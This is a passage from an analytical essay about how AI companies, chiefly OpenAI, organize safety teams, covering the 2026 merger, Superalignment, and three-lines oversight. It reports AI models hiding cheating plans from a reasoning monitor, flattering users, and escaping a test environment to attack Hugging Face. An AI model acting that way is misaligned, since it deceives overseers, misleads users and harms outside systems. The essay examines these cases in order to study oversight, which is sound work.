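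In its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that it had no launch test for flattery. A few expert testers felt that the finished model was slightly off, but they had only that impression to set against good measurements, and the company released it. A safety researcher present when someone proposed the new reward could have asked what it would encourage and had a test ready before launch.

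Some choices about rewards also affect what safety staff can see later. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used such a monitor in training and penalized a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan. If a post-training team did this without consulting anyone, the staff who checked the model before launch might miss the cheating because the reasoning would look innocent.

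The tests need preparation too. Experts may take months to write and try out a good biology test, and someone has to keep the questions out of the training data. A team that first hears of a model shortly before launch has to use the tests it already has, even if they don't cover something new the model can do.

Late fixes are also usually larger than they look. Extra training to remove one bad behavior can change others, so staff have to repeat finished tests. By then, product teams have built features around the model, and the company may have promised the computers to the next training run. When releases are only weeks apart, a manager may also be tempted to promise a fix in the next model, and then make the same promise again.

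Working inside research should also give safety staff better access to training code, computing power and early versions of models. They could read the code to see what a reward measures instead of relying on a colleague's description. They could test a disputed source of data by comparing a small model trained with it to one trained without it, and they could check early versions of a model for the point at which a dangerous ability appears. An outsider who had only the finished GPT-4o could have shown that it flattered people, but would have struggled to trace the flattery to the thumbs-up reward.

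Some harm can happen before launch, and a team that only checks finished models will miss it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a perfect launch review would not have prevented this. Preventing it required people who understood both security and the models to be involved during the tests, which is close to Brockman's stated reason for the restructuring.

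All of this supports involving safety staff early and giving them good access. It is a weaker argument for making them report to research, because OpenAI's safety staff had some of that access before the merger. Heidecke's work covered reward systems as well as tests for dangerous abilities. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which Jain co-wrote, describes training models to be as helpful as they safely can when a request might be risky. Older methods taught them either to comply fully or to refuse. OpenAI used the new method in GPT-5, which it released in the same month that Heidecke, according to The Verge, was reporting directly to Altman.

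A defender of the merger can answer that such projects depend on the goodwill of the people who run post-training, and that if those people won't cooperate, someone who manages both groups can tell them to. That would save time at a company that always has a new model on the way, although Altman could have given the same order when he managed both groups.

### The Preparedness Framework and the Safety Advisory Group

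OpenAI kept its *Preparedness Framework* through these changes. In early August, about a week after the reported end of the Preparedness team, it used the framework's highest danger level, "critical", when it slowed work on an upcoming model. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the lower level, "high", and during development as well for a "critical" one. Staff can hardly enforce safeguards during development if they first see a model when it is finished, so rules that OpenAI wrote before the merger give Chen's argument some support.

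The Safety Advisory Group applies these levels and judges how much risk remains after a model's safeguards are in place. It only advises, so Altman or someone he names decides whether to accept that risk.

In early 2025 OpenAI put this group in charge of all its safety governance, the spokesperson told Obsolete. Agarwal was the chair and made "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI did not name the other members. A former employee told Obsolete that even people inside the company could not easily find out what it had promised on safety or who was working on it. The group may still have had a chair after Agarwal left in July 2026, since the position rotates.

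The merger could weaken the group without any change to its rules. Under the arrangement The Verge described in 2025, a member from safety and a member from research had different bosses, and only Altman was above them both. Now both probably report up to Chen, so either would be opposing their own boss by advising against a launch that Chen wanted. The framework would also allow Altman to name Chen to make the final decision. Chen would then oversee training the model, manage the staff who test it and decide whether to release it.

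The board is further from research. Its Safety and Security Committee at first included Altman, but he left in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This is real authority to stop a release, and moving the safety teams did not change it. But the committee's members are outside directors, who will mostly hear about a model from the executives who want to launch it.

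### One person responsible for speed and safety

According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again. Its head of safety is leaving*, critics of the July merger argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Glaese and Chen are both responsible for advancing the research and making it safe, so they have to overrule one of their own goals when the two conflict.

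Glaese's background makes this less worrying. Before joining OpenAI, she was first author of the 2022 paper on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that learned from people's judgments about whether its answers broke any of a list of rules. Few research executives have worked on safety so directly. But the reporting line would also apply to any successor, and people at OpenAI change jobs often. Preparedness has had at least three heads since late 2023.

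Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) gave a reason to worry even about well-meaning managers. When a worker has several tasks and the employer strongly rewards one that is easy to measure, the worker neglects those that are harder to measure. Paying teachers by test scores is the usual example. At an AI company, launch dates and benchmark scores are easy to measure, while a disaster that didn't happen is nearly impossible to measure. Holmström and Milgrom suggested weaker rewards for the measurable task, or splitting the tasks between two people. A company that wants to keep the merged job could choose the weaker rewards and judge its research chief less on how fast models come out, though this would be difficult for a company racing Anthropic and Google.

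The best reply is that someone always has to trade speed against safety, and it should be a person who understands both. Separate heads of safety and research each have an incentive to exaggerate, because a month's delay does little harm to the head of safety and the head of research gets little credit for avoiding an accident. They take their disputes to a chief executive who knows less about the model than either of them and may just pick a midpoint between their positions. A leader in charge of both can decide how long a delay each flaw justifies, if any, and can move people from research to safety without negotiating.

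This works well if the leader makes the tradeoff openly. When two heads disagree, each has to persuade a third person, which leaves a record. A single leader can settle the matter privately and may not even notice doing so. OpenAI could fix much of this with little effort if Glaese wrote down what it would take to fix each serious flaw and what risk would remain if the company launched anyway, then sent this to the Safety Advisory Group before the decision. Without a record like this, the reply mostly depends on the leader being a very good manager.

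Having several managers between safety staff and the chief executive is a problem even if the managers are good. A warning from OpenAI's lead on biological risks now passes through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reaches Altman, unless it goes through the advisory group. If each of them passed on four warnings in five, about half would reach him. Managers are supposed to filter out false alarms, so losing half is not necessarily bad. But two of the three are also responsible for the pace of research, so both are likely to err toward holding back warnings that would slow it.

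David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic in October. He wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigor found in nuclear plants. He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In an interview with Simon (2026), published as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he repeated that the culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening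 its safety and security practices.

Robinson was one employee, and he was complaining more about the company's culture than its organization chart. But he and Chen both started from the fact that launches now come very quickly. Chen's answer was to bring safety in earlier, which could prevent many problems but can't give anyone more time to deal with those that still turn up late. To provide that time, Glaese or Chen would have to slow down their own research.

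## A dedicated safety team with its own authority

The simplest reason to have a dedicated safety team is that a head of safety who does not also run research can ask for a two-week delay without giving up any goal of their own. Defenders of dedicated teams also think these teams do work that nobody else would. OpenAI's history partly tests these claims, because it set up several separate teams in 2023 and 2024 and has since closed three of them.

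### What a separate team can do

Product teams have good reasons to fix problems that users complain about, but much less reason to work on problems that may appear in three years, in a model nobody has built yet. A separate team can spend all its time on those future problems.

Long-term safety research has produced useful methods before. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Five years later the same basic method, training a model on people's preferences, helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) likewise notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling current models came from researchers who mainly worried about future ones. But OpenAI in 2017 was a small laboratory with no products or customers,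 so this example is better evidence for long-term research than for a separate reporting line.

A separate team can also hold every product to the same standard. Suppose the team behind a coding tool tolerates a jailbreak that works one time in twenty, while the team behind a voice assistant tolerates one that works one time in three. Each team may have a sensible argument about its own product, but someone who wants help with a weapon will use the voice assistant. One group that reviews both products can set a single limit and keep it from one launch to the next.

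A dedicated safety team may create checks that a product team would have little reason to create. In his October 2024 post *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage wrote that the policy teams he led had started OpenAI's program for letting outsiders attack its models and had driven the first several system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes about a new model's tests and risks.

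Finally, members of a separate team can object to a launch without asking permission from the manager whose launch they would delay. The head of their team takes the objection to the chief executive, and the manager has to argue with an equal instead of a subordinate.

### How merging takes these things away

A company can lose all of this without dismissing anyone. Suppose it moves a safety team of twenty into research, and everyone keeps their job title and pay. In the first month a launch is running late, so the research manager borrows four people from a long-term project to write tests. The request is reasonable, but the next launch is six weeks away and needs tests too, so the four never go back. Nobody has canceled the project, and outsiders who count the company's safety staff see no change.

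The common standard disappears in much the same way. The specialists now sit in different groups and agree on limits with the leaders they work beside. Each exception makes sense in its own context, but no one is responsible for comparing the exceptions any longer. A specialist who thinks a release is unsafe also has to tell the person who promised the release.

Hiring has a slower effect. A research manager with one vacancy will usually prefer the candidate who can speed up the next model. After a few years, the company may have few people who would object to much of what it does, even if many of its employees still have the title of safety researcher.

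Some people also leave by choice. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. When OpenAI closed the team, it let the members look for other jobs in the company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she quit. She said that about half the team left rather than take another job, according to Sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but she also said that the approach to safety at Musk's company xAI was probably worse than OpenAI's.

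A company that merges its teams could protect itself against part of this by reserving a fixed share of safety researchers' time for long-term work and by writing down one standard for all its products, as OpenAI did in its *Preparedness Framework*. But the person enforcing these rules would also be the one most tempted to make exceptions.

### Whose disagreement must be answered

The deeper argument for a separate safety team is that it preserves jurisdiction, Abbott's term for the recognized right to judge. In a merged organization, a research manager weighs safety judgments against the launch date, the cost and competitors' upcoming releases. Even if the manager does this honestly, the company no longer has anyone whose disagreement it must answer.

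Hospitals divide a similar decision between doctors. A surgeon decides with the patient whether to operate, but a pathologist decides whether the tissue is cancerous. The surgeon can ask for a second opinion, but can't overrule the diagnosis to suit a crowded operating schedule. Defenders of a separate safety team want its findings to have a similar status. The comparison is imperfect because "safe enough" is less definite than cancer and is partly a decision about how much risk to accept.

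The argument has five premises:

1. Safety and speed conflict often enough to matter.
2. A manager who is responsible for both can settle a conflict without answering the people who object.
3. Managers in this position choose speed too often.
4. A group outside research with the recognized right to judge safety would prevent some of these mistakes.
5. Preventing them would be worth the delays and other costs.

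If all five are true, a company should give that right to a group outside research.

Someone who manages both sides of a conflict can settle it without answering anyone's objections, though a company could limit this by requiring a written reply to every serious objection. Whether the delays are worthwhile is partly a value judgment about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against the benefits of getting a better model to people sooner.

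The other three premises are empirical. The easiest one to show is that safety and speed conflict. Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between its safety researchers and its commercial staff. People familiar with the launch of GPT-4o said OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the model's safety.

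It is much harder to show that managers choose speed too often, or that a separate group would stop them. The best evidence would be a comparison of launch decisions about similar flaws at companies with and without such a group, but companies mostly keep these records private. A separate group might also fail to stop managers because leaders can avoid its review by deciding that a model doesn't need one. According to Sarkariforms, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly said the company's lawyers had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review by an internal safety board. McCauley had voted to fire Altman, so she is not a neutral witness. But if she is right, the safety board lost its say over a model because Altman said no review was needed. A group with real authority would have to choose for itself which models to review.

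### Superalignment and its 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Companies mostly train models by having people judge their answers, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years. The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, check it thoroughly, and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. No product needed this research in 2023, so it was the kind of work that defenders of separate safety teams want those teams to do.

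Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The announcement was also a job advertisement, and the promise must have made the jobs more attractive.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work said it received far less in the company's regular budget, which leaders reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew,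 the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share had been about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

Superalignment therefore had its own leaders and agenda, but other executives controlled the chips it needed. The team still published research, including a December 2023 experiment in which a model about as capable as the 2019 system GPT-2 supplied the answers used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 did considerably better than the weaker model on language tasks, which gave some hope that people could one day supervise systems smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

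It is less clear whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise. In its announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. One source told Kahn that the company never explained how it would count the 20 percent. It might have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. A team with 1 or 2 percent would have been on schedule under the slower plan, which would run until July 2027.

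In August 2024 Altman described the commitment more broadly, writing that it covered "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. Under that definition, it could include teaching ChatGPT to refuse everyday harmful requests, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of compute would have shrunk as OpenAI acquired more, because the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. Suppose this was 100 units and the team received 5 units a year. If OpenAI's total supply doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth. A safety team that wants to keep its share should ask for a percentage of each year's total.

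OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to refuse the team's requests for chips. In November 2023, demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new paid ChatGPT subscribers for about a month. A manager could point to customers already waiting for those chips, whereas the team's research on controlling superintelligence met no immediate demand.

Company politics probably made the compute shortage worse. Sutskever was on the board and voted to fire Altman that same month. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after this, and people familiar with the team said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If the majority are right, much of the team's compute depended on Sutskever's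 relationship with the chief executive.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever formally left. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. Goldman (2024) reported that he told the remaining employees he believed they could "ship" the needed change in culture. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members into other research groups.

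William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar account to a Senate subcommittee under his own name, which makes it more useful than another anonymous quote. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

### Isolation and hostility

Altman and Brockman answered Leike by arguing for integration, two years before the 2026 merger. They wrote that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work for more powerful ones. It is reasonable to worry that safety teams separate from the builders can spend years on a problem that real models turn out not to have.

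It fits Superalignment only partly, because the team used GPT-4 in its best-known experiment and so was not cut off from the company's most capable models. But a team that reviews launches would need much more than a finished model. A company can require its training teams to hand over every major version as soon as it exists, but it is harder to make them mention that something odd happened in last night's training run, because people mostly tell such things to colleagues they like.

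Hostility is therefore a serious problem for a separate team. About two weeks after the resignations, The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought keeping Superalignment separate might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". It also said critics had good reason to doubt the new structure, which seemed to put more power directly under Altman.

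At OpenAI it is hard to tell how much of the hostility came from the safety team's separation, since one of the team's leaders had just helped to fire the chief executive. Some friction also comes with the work, because anyone who delays a launch will annoy the people who wanted it. The damage is greatest when builders start hiding things from the safety team. The team can reduce this risk by helping to fix the flaws it finds, but it then has to judge its own repairs, which a separate team is supposed to avoid.

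Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman that some of the reassigned researchers had joined teams where they could do similar projects. But he estimated that the number of people working on long-term safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 over several months of 2024, and he thought people were "sort of individually giving up". Kokotajlo himself had quit in April, before OpenAI closed Superalignment, so the closure can't explain every departure.

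### AGI Readiness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brundage, who led the team, advised OpenAI's executives and board. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would move the team's members to other teams.

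Many people took Brundage's departure as another protest, but his own account was milder. He wanted more freedom to publish, because OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He thought he could be less biased outside the industry. He also felt he had done much of what he set out to do, since he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about OpenAI's gaps. He encouraged people to work at OpenAI.

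His most quoted line was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. If he was right about the leaders, his team had access to the company's most powerful people, and they largely agreed with its main conclusion. Even so, nothing obliged them to act on the team's advice or to explain why they had not.

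The team's responsibilities had also been shrinking. According to Meyer, Brundage had once worked on safety testing and current policy questions, but his job had narrowed to the arrival of AGI as OpenAI hired senior people with political experience. The economic researchers on his team were moving to work under a new chief economist. Meyer guessed that this might have finally led Brundage to leave, but Brundage had not responded to his questions. Fast-growing companies often put new executives above or beside early employees, so OpenAI may have weakened the team without intending to.

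Brundage's reasons for leaving raise a problem for separate teams as well as merged ones. He wrote that it was hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest. A head of safety with a separate budget still works for the company and usually owns shares in it. But Brundage thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to benefit from being done outside the company.

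### Mission Alignment

Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to a team called Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam had started building in September 2024. When OpenAI disbanded the team early in 2026, many reports described this as the loss of another group of safety researchers. The name probably misled reporters, because "alignment" usually means technical work on models.

The team's main job was to explain OpenAI's mission. A spokesperson described it as a support unit that did this for employees and the public, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. TechCrunch's story about the closure exists in two versions. Ftrain quoted one, which said OpenAI had disbanded a team "designed to communicate the company's mission". The other, which survives in a copy titled *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, said the team had worked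 on "safe" and "trustworthy" AI. That version called Achiam the former head of the Alignment team and quoted a job advertisement for that team, which is a different group and does technical research.

The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether a separate team can make models safer. People who cite it alongside Superalignment as proof that OpenAI keeps closing its safety teams have a weaker case than they think. The closure may still matter to anyone who relied on the projects that came from AGI Readiness, because those projects had to move for the second time in about sixteen months.

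### What a separate team would need

These closures support critics of separate safety teams at least as much as defenders. Defenders can say that OpenAI kept closing groups that existed to think about the long term, or denying them resources. Critics can reply that those groups were already separate, yet Superalignment did not get its chips and AGI Readiness had no control over what OpenAI did with its advice. Both sides are right, because neither team had the power to stop a release. OpenAI had even left the safety of ChatGPT and other current models to groups other than Superalignment.

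A team like this can end up being kept for show, even if nobody planned it that way. OpenAI's leaders may have meant their promise in July 2023 and then found a more urgent use for the chips every quarter. Meanwhile, the public announcement would still have attracted recruits and reassured outsiders. Musk's jibe about a "fake department" with no power describes this quite well, although his own remedy was to have no department. A team's authority is better judged by whether it has ever obtained something the company's leaders would have preferred to refuse, such as scarce chips or a delayed launch, than by its name or size.

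A dedicated team with real authority would need a budget that it does not have to request again every quarter, and its head would need some protection against being removed. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the Preparedness team the year before, to another research role. Whatever the reason, a head of safety who knows that the chief executive can do this may object less often. A company could require board approval for such a move, as many banks do for removing their chief risk officer.

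The team would also need authority to stop launches, perhaps in a limited form. For example, the head of safety could hold any launch for ten days, and the chief executive could overrule the hold only by giving written reasons to the board. The company would then have to respond to the team's objections, but the team couldn't block a product forever. If the team held four launches in a year over suspected flaws and three of the flaws turned out to be minor, the company would have lost a month to false alarms. That delay might be justified if the fourth flaw would have helped someone attack a water system, but it could also let a less careful rival take the company's customers.

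All of this would still depend on leaders who wanted it. Altman told the New Yorker that his outlook differs from much of traditional AI safety, according to Tech Brew. A chief executive who feels that way is unlikely to give a safety team much power or to leave it alone afterward. Saunders asked Congress for an independent oversight organization and for outside testing before and after a release. He and other current and former AI company employees had already written in an open letter that they did not think special corporate structures would be enough. A company's leaders can usually undo such a structure, and OpenAI's leaders closed the Superalignment team ten months after announcing it.

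## Safety staff inside teams, with a separate group to check them

A company can have both safety staff who work with the builders and safety staff who can object to them. The people who train and ship the model can do most of the safety work, while a smaller group outside those teams checks it. On this view, the builders are responsible for the hazards because they control them, but someone else should judge the result because the builders want to launch. The separate group can be small because it doesn't filter the data or write the fixes, but it has to understand the work well enough to find problems in it.

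### The three lines

Most large companies already have a version of this, which auditors call the three lines model. Schuett (2022) writes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that the model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators pressed banks to manage risk better. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it.

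In Schuett's plan for an AI company, the first line is the research and product teams, which look for hazards, reduce them and tell the board how much risk remains. The person who leads each research project or product is responsible for this work, and one executive, such as the chief technology officer, has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advised against splitting ultimate responsibility between two executives, because that would dilute it.

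The second line helps the first and also challenges it. Its staff might write the procedure for testing a safety filter, advise a team that has never run such a test, and then check whether the team has interpreted the results correctly. A chief risk officer would usually lead it. Schuett would give this work to the risk management, legal and compliance staff, and thinks AI companies should arguably not give it to their technical safety teams, which rarely see managing risk as their responsibility.

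That advice is hard for a frontier developer to follow, because the people who can judge the quality of safety tests are mostly safety researchers. A compliance officer can confirm that someone ran the biology tests, but usually can't tell whether they were any good. A company that wants a competent second line would probably have to divide its safety researchers, so that some help the builders and others only check the work.

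The third line, internal audit, reports to the board. The board's outside members work part-time and, without internal audit, would depend on what the executives tell them. The chief risk officer gives the board an estimate of the risk, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* suggests, for example, that auditors could sit in on meetings where staff discuss test results and challenge overly optimistic interpretations. They could also interview people to find out whether a company follows its safety policy in substance or only on paper, and take reports from an engineer whose research lead has threatened to fire them for speaking up.

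Internal audit is too slow to judge each model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after three launches. Audits of models also go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. Audits of how the company makes decisions stay valid for longer and interfere less with the people building the models. Auditors are therefore better suited to checking whether past warnings reached the right people than whether an upcoming model is safe.

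The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version of the Three Lines Model in 2020. It may be less strict than people who cite it expect. The lines are roles that need not match departments, and a company may combine the first and second or keep them separate. Only internal audit must be independent of management. OpenAI could therefore call the safety staff in its research organization a second line without moving anyone. People who want a separate safety group need a stricter rule, such as the one in the European Union's code of practice that bars the executive who monitors risk from running research or product.

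There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk, only studies of internal audit on its own. One of these surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. The audits may have reduced risk, or they may only have reassured the managers. The model's popularity is also weak evidence that it works, because regulators recommended it and companies tend to keep the structures they have.

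### Embedded staff

A company can also embed safety staff in each team and have a separate safety group decide their pay and promotion. BP chose this structure after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

Software companies have used a similar arrangement for reliability. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, often work closely with the developers of one product but have their own managers. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer et al., 2016) describes how the two groups avoid arguing about every launch by agreeing in advance on how often the service may fail. A target of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The developers can release what they like until those minutes are used up. Releases then stop until the service is reliable again.

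An embedded safety researcher could make a similar agreement with a post-training team, for instance that no known jailbreak for weapons requests may work more than 1% of the time. In launch week, the researcher would then only have to report a number instead of persuading an anxious manager. But a jailbreak can go unnoticed, unlike a service outage. The company can count only the jailbreaks that somebody has found, so a limit like this also gives people a reason not to look very hard for them.

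Giving the promotion decision to a safety manager protects embedded staff less than it seems to. The manager doesn't see the daily work and will ask the team's leader about it, so a leader whose launch was delayed still influences the review. The manager can reduce this problem by asking several teammates and reading the researcher's findings directly. The researcher's future job prospects are harder to protect. If the safety group has thirty positions and the research organization has a thousand, an ambitious researcher's next job is probably in the research organization.

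### The five days with a separate check

The hypothetical company with the water-utility flaw has five days until launch. Suppose its tester works inside the team and a separate safety group checks the team's work. The tester tells the team's leader and the safety group on the same day. The leader is responsible for the problem and has to propose a response. A proper fix would take two weeks, so the leader proposes launching on time with a filter that blocks nine out of ten successful attacks, which would reduce the method's success rate from one in three to one in thirty.

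The second line's job is to look for what is wrong with this plan. The obvious question is how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt is independent, the chances are:

| Attempts | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 29% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 97% |

The filter would stop a curious teenager but not someone patient enough to spend a weekend on it. The group might accept the launch if the company could also spot accounts that keep trying and cut them off after a few attempts. If the company couldn't, the group would hold the launch or, if it had no authority to do so, take this table to the chief executive. The builders could have done the same arithmetic, but they have five days to make the filter work, and nobody has asked them to show how it could fail.

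Internal audit contributes nothing that week. A few months later, an auditor could ask why the earlier tests used only short conversations and whether the safety group was really informed on the first day, then report the findings to the board. Schuett notes a complaint from other industries that internal audit often steps in too late. That is true for this launch, but the answers could help with the next one.

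The tester gets two sensible requests in the same week but has time for only one. The team's leader wants the tester to finish the remaining tests on the launch checklist, and the safety manager wants to know whether the same trick works on power stations.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Several groups at Anthropic do parts of this work. The Safeguards team writes the usage policies, builds systems that detect misuse and works with the teams that fine-tune Claude, according to the company's August 2025 post *Building safeguards for Claude*. This is mostly first-line work, though specialists do it. The Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Fortune reported in September 2025 that this team was part of the policy organization under Jack Clark, a co-founder, so its testers did not report to the people who trained the models.

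A third group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, looks for ways in which Anthropic's methods for aligning and evaluating its models could fail. In 2025 it had a clear second-line job, reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates models, also reviewed the report. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion, though METR disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic published both reviews with the report, while few companies let outsiders see what their checkers think.

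The stress-testing team is less separate than an auditor would be. Its members write papers with Anthropic's other alignment researchers, whose work they may later have to criticize. Higher up, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk report is adequate, and in October 2024 the company gave the latter role to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Kaplan surely understands the models, but this makes one person responsible for some of the research and some of the checking, much as OpenAI's merger did.

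Google DeepMind separates the testing more explicitly. In its 2025 reports on its Gemini models, the company described two sets of safety tests. The team that develops a model runs one set during training to see whether the model is improving. A group outside that team runs the other set, called assurance evaluations, to inform the decision about release. The developers hear the main findings but don't see the test prompts, which keeps them from training the model to pass those particular tests.

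Two internal councils review the results or the plans that follow from them. In an April 2025 post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by its chief operating officer and the head of its responsibility work, and an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist. Under the February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, councils like these review and approve the plan when a model comes close to a dangerous level of ability. A chief operating officer has less at stake in a research result than a head of research does, but probably just as much at stake in a product's success.

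Google DeepMind also belongs to Alphabet, which has an internal audit function. Schuett found in 2022 that large technology companies usually focused their internal audits on business risks such as lawsuits, and that smaller AI laboratories mostly had no internal audit function. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal audit and Nasdaq doesn't, but in either case the auditors would probably spend most of their time on the accounts unless the board told them otherwise.

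These documents omit much of the information needed to judge how separate the checkers are. They don't include who sets the pay of the staff who run Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations, who could disband Anthropic's stress-testing team, or any launches that these groups have delayed. An outsider can see that both companies have people whose job is to check, but not whether those people have ever prevailed in an important disagreement.

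### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised to set up something close to the three lines. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that governments might later turn it into law. Trump called it "morally binding." Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start," according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

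The Accord has four layers. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release, and stop the models from hacking into systems without authorization. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. This resembles the three lines, except that one internal team seems to cover the work of both the second line and internal audit.

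The Accord gives that team a large duty without stating how the team can fulfill it. Companies must "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls are working and "that any issues are remediated," as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. That sentence doesn't mention delaying a launch or a training run, and it can be read two ways. A head of safety could argue that the team can't ensure a two-week fix five days before a launch unless it can delay the launch, so the company has promised it that power. A chief executive could reply that the team only has the power to check and report.

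The board committee may help the team more than the word "empower" does. If the committee hears from the team directly, the team can raise a warning without going through the executives who want to launch. On the day of the signing, Basu noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger, but they lacked someone above them who would act on it.

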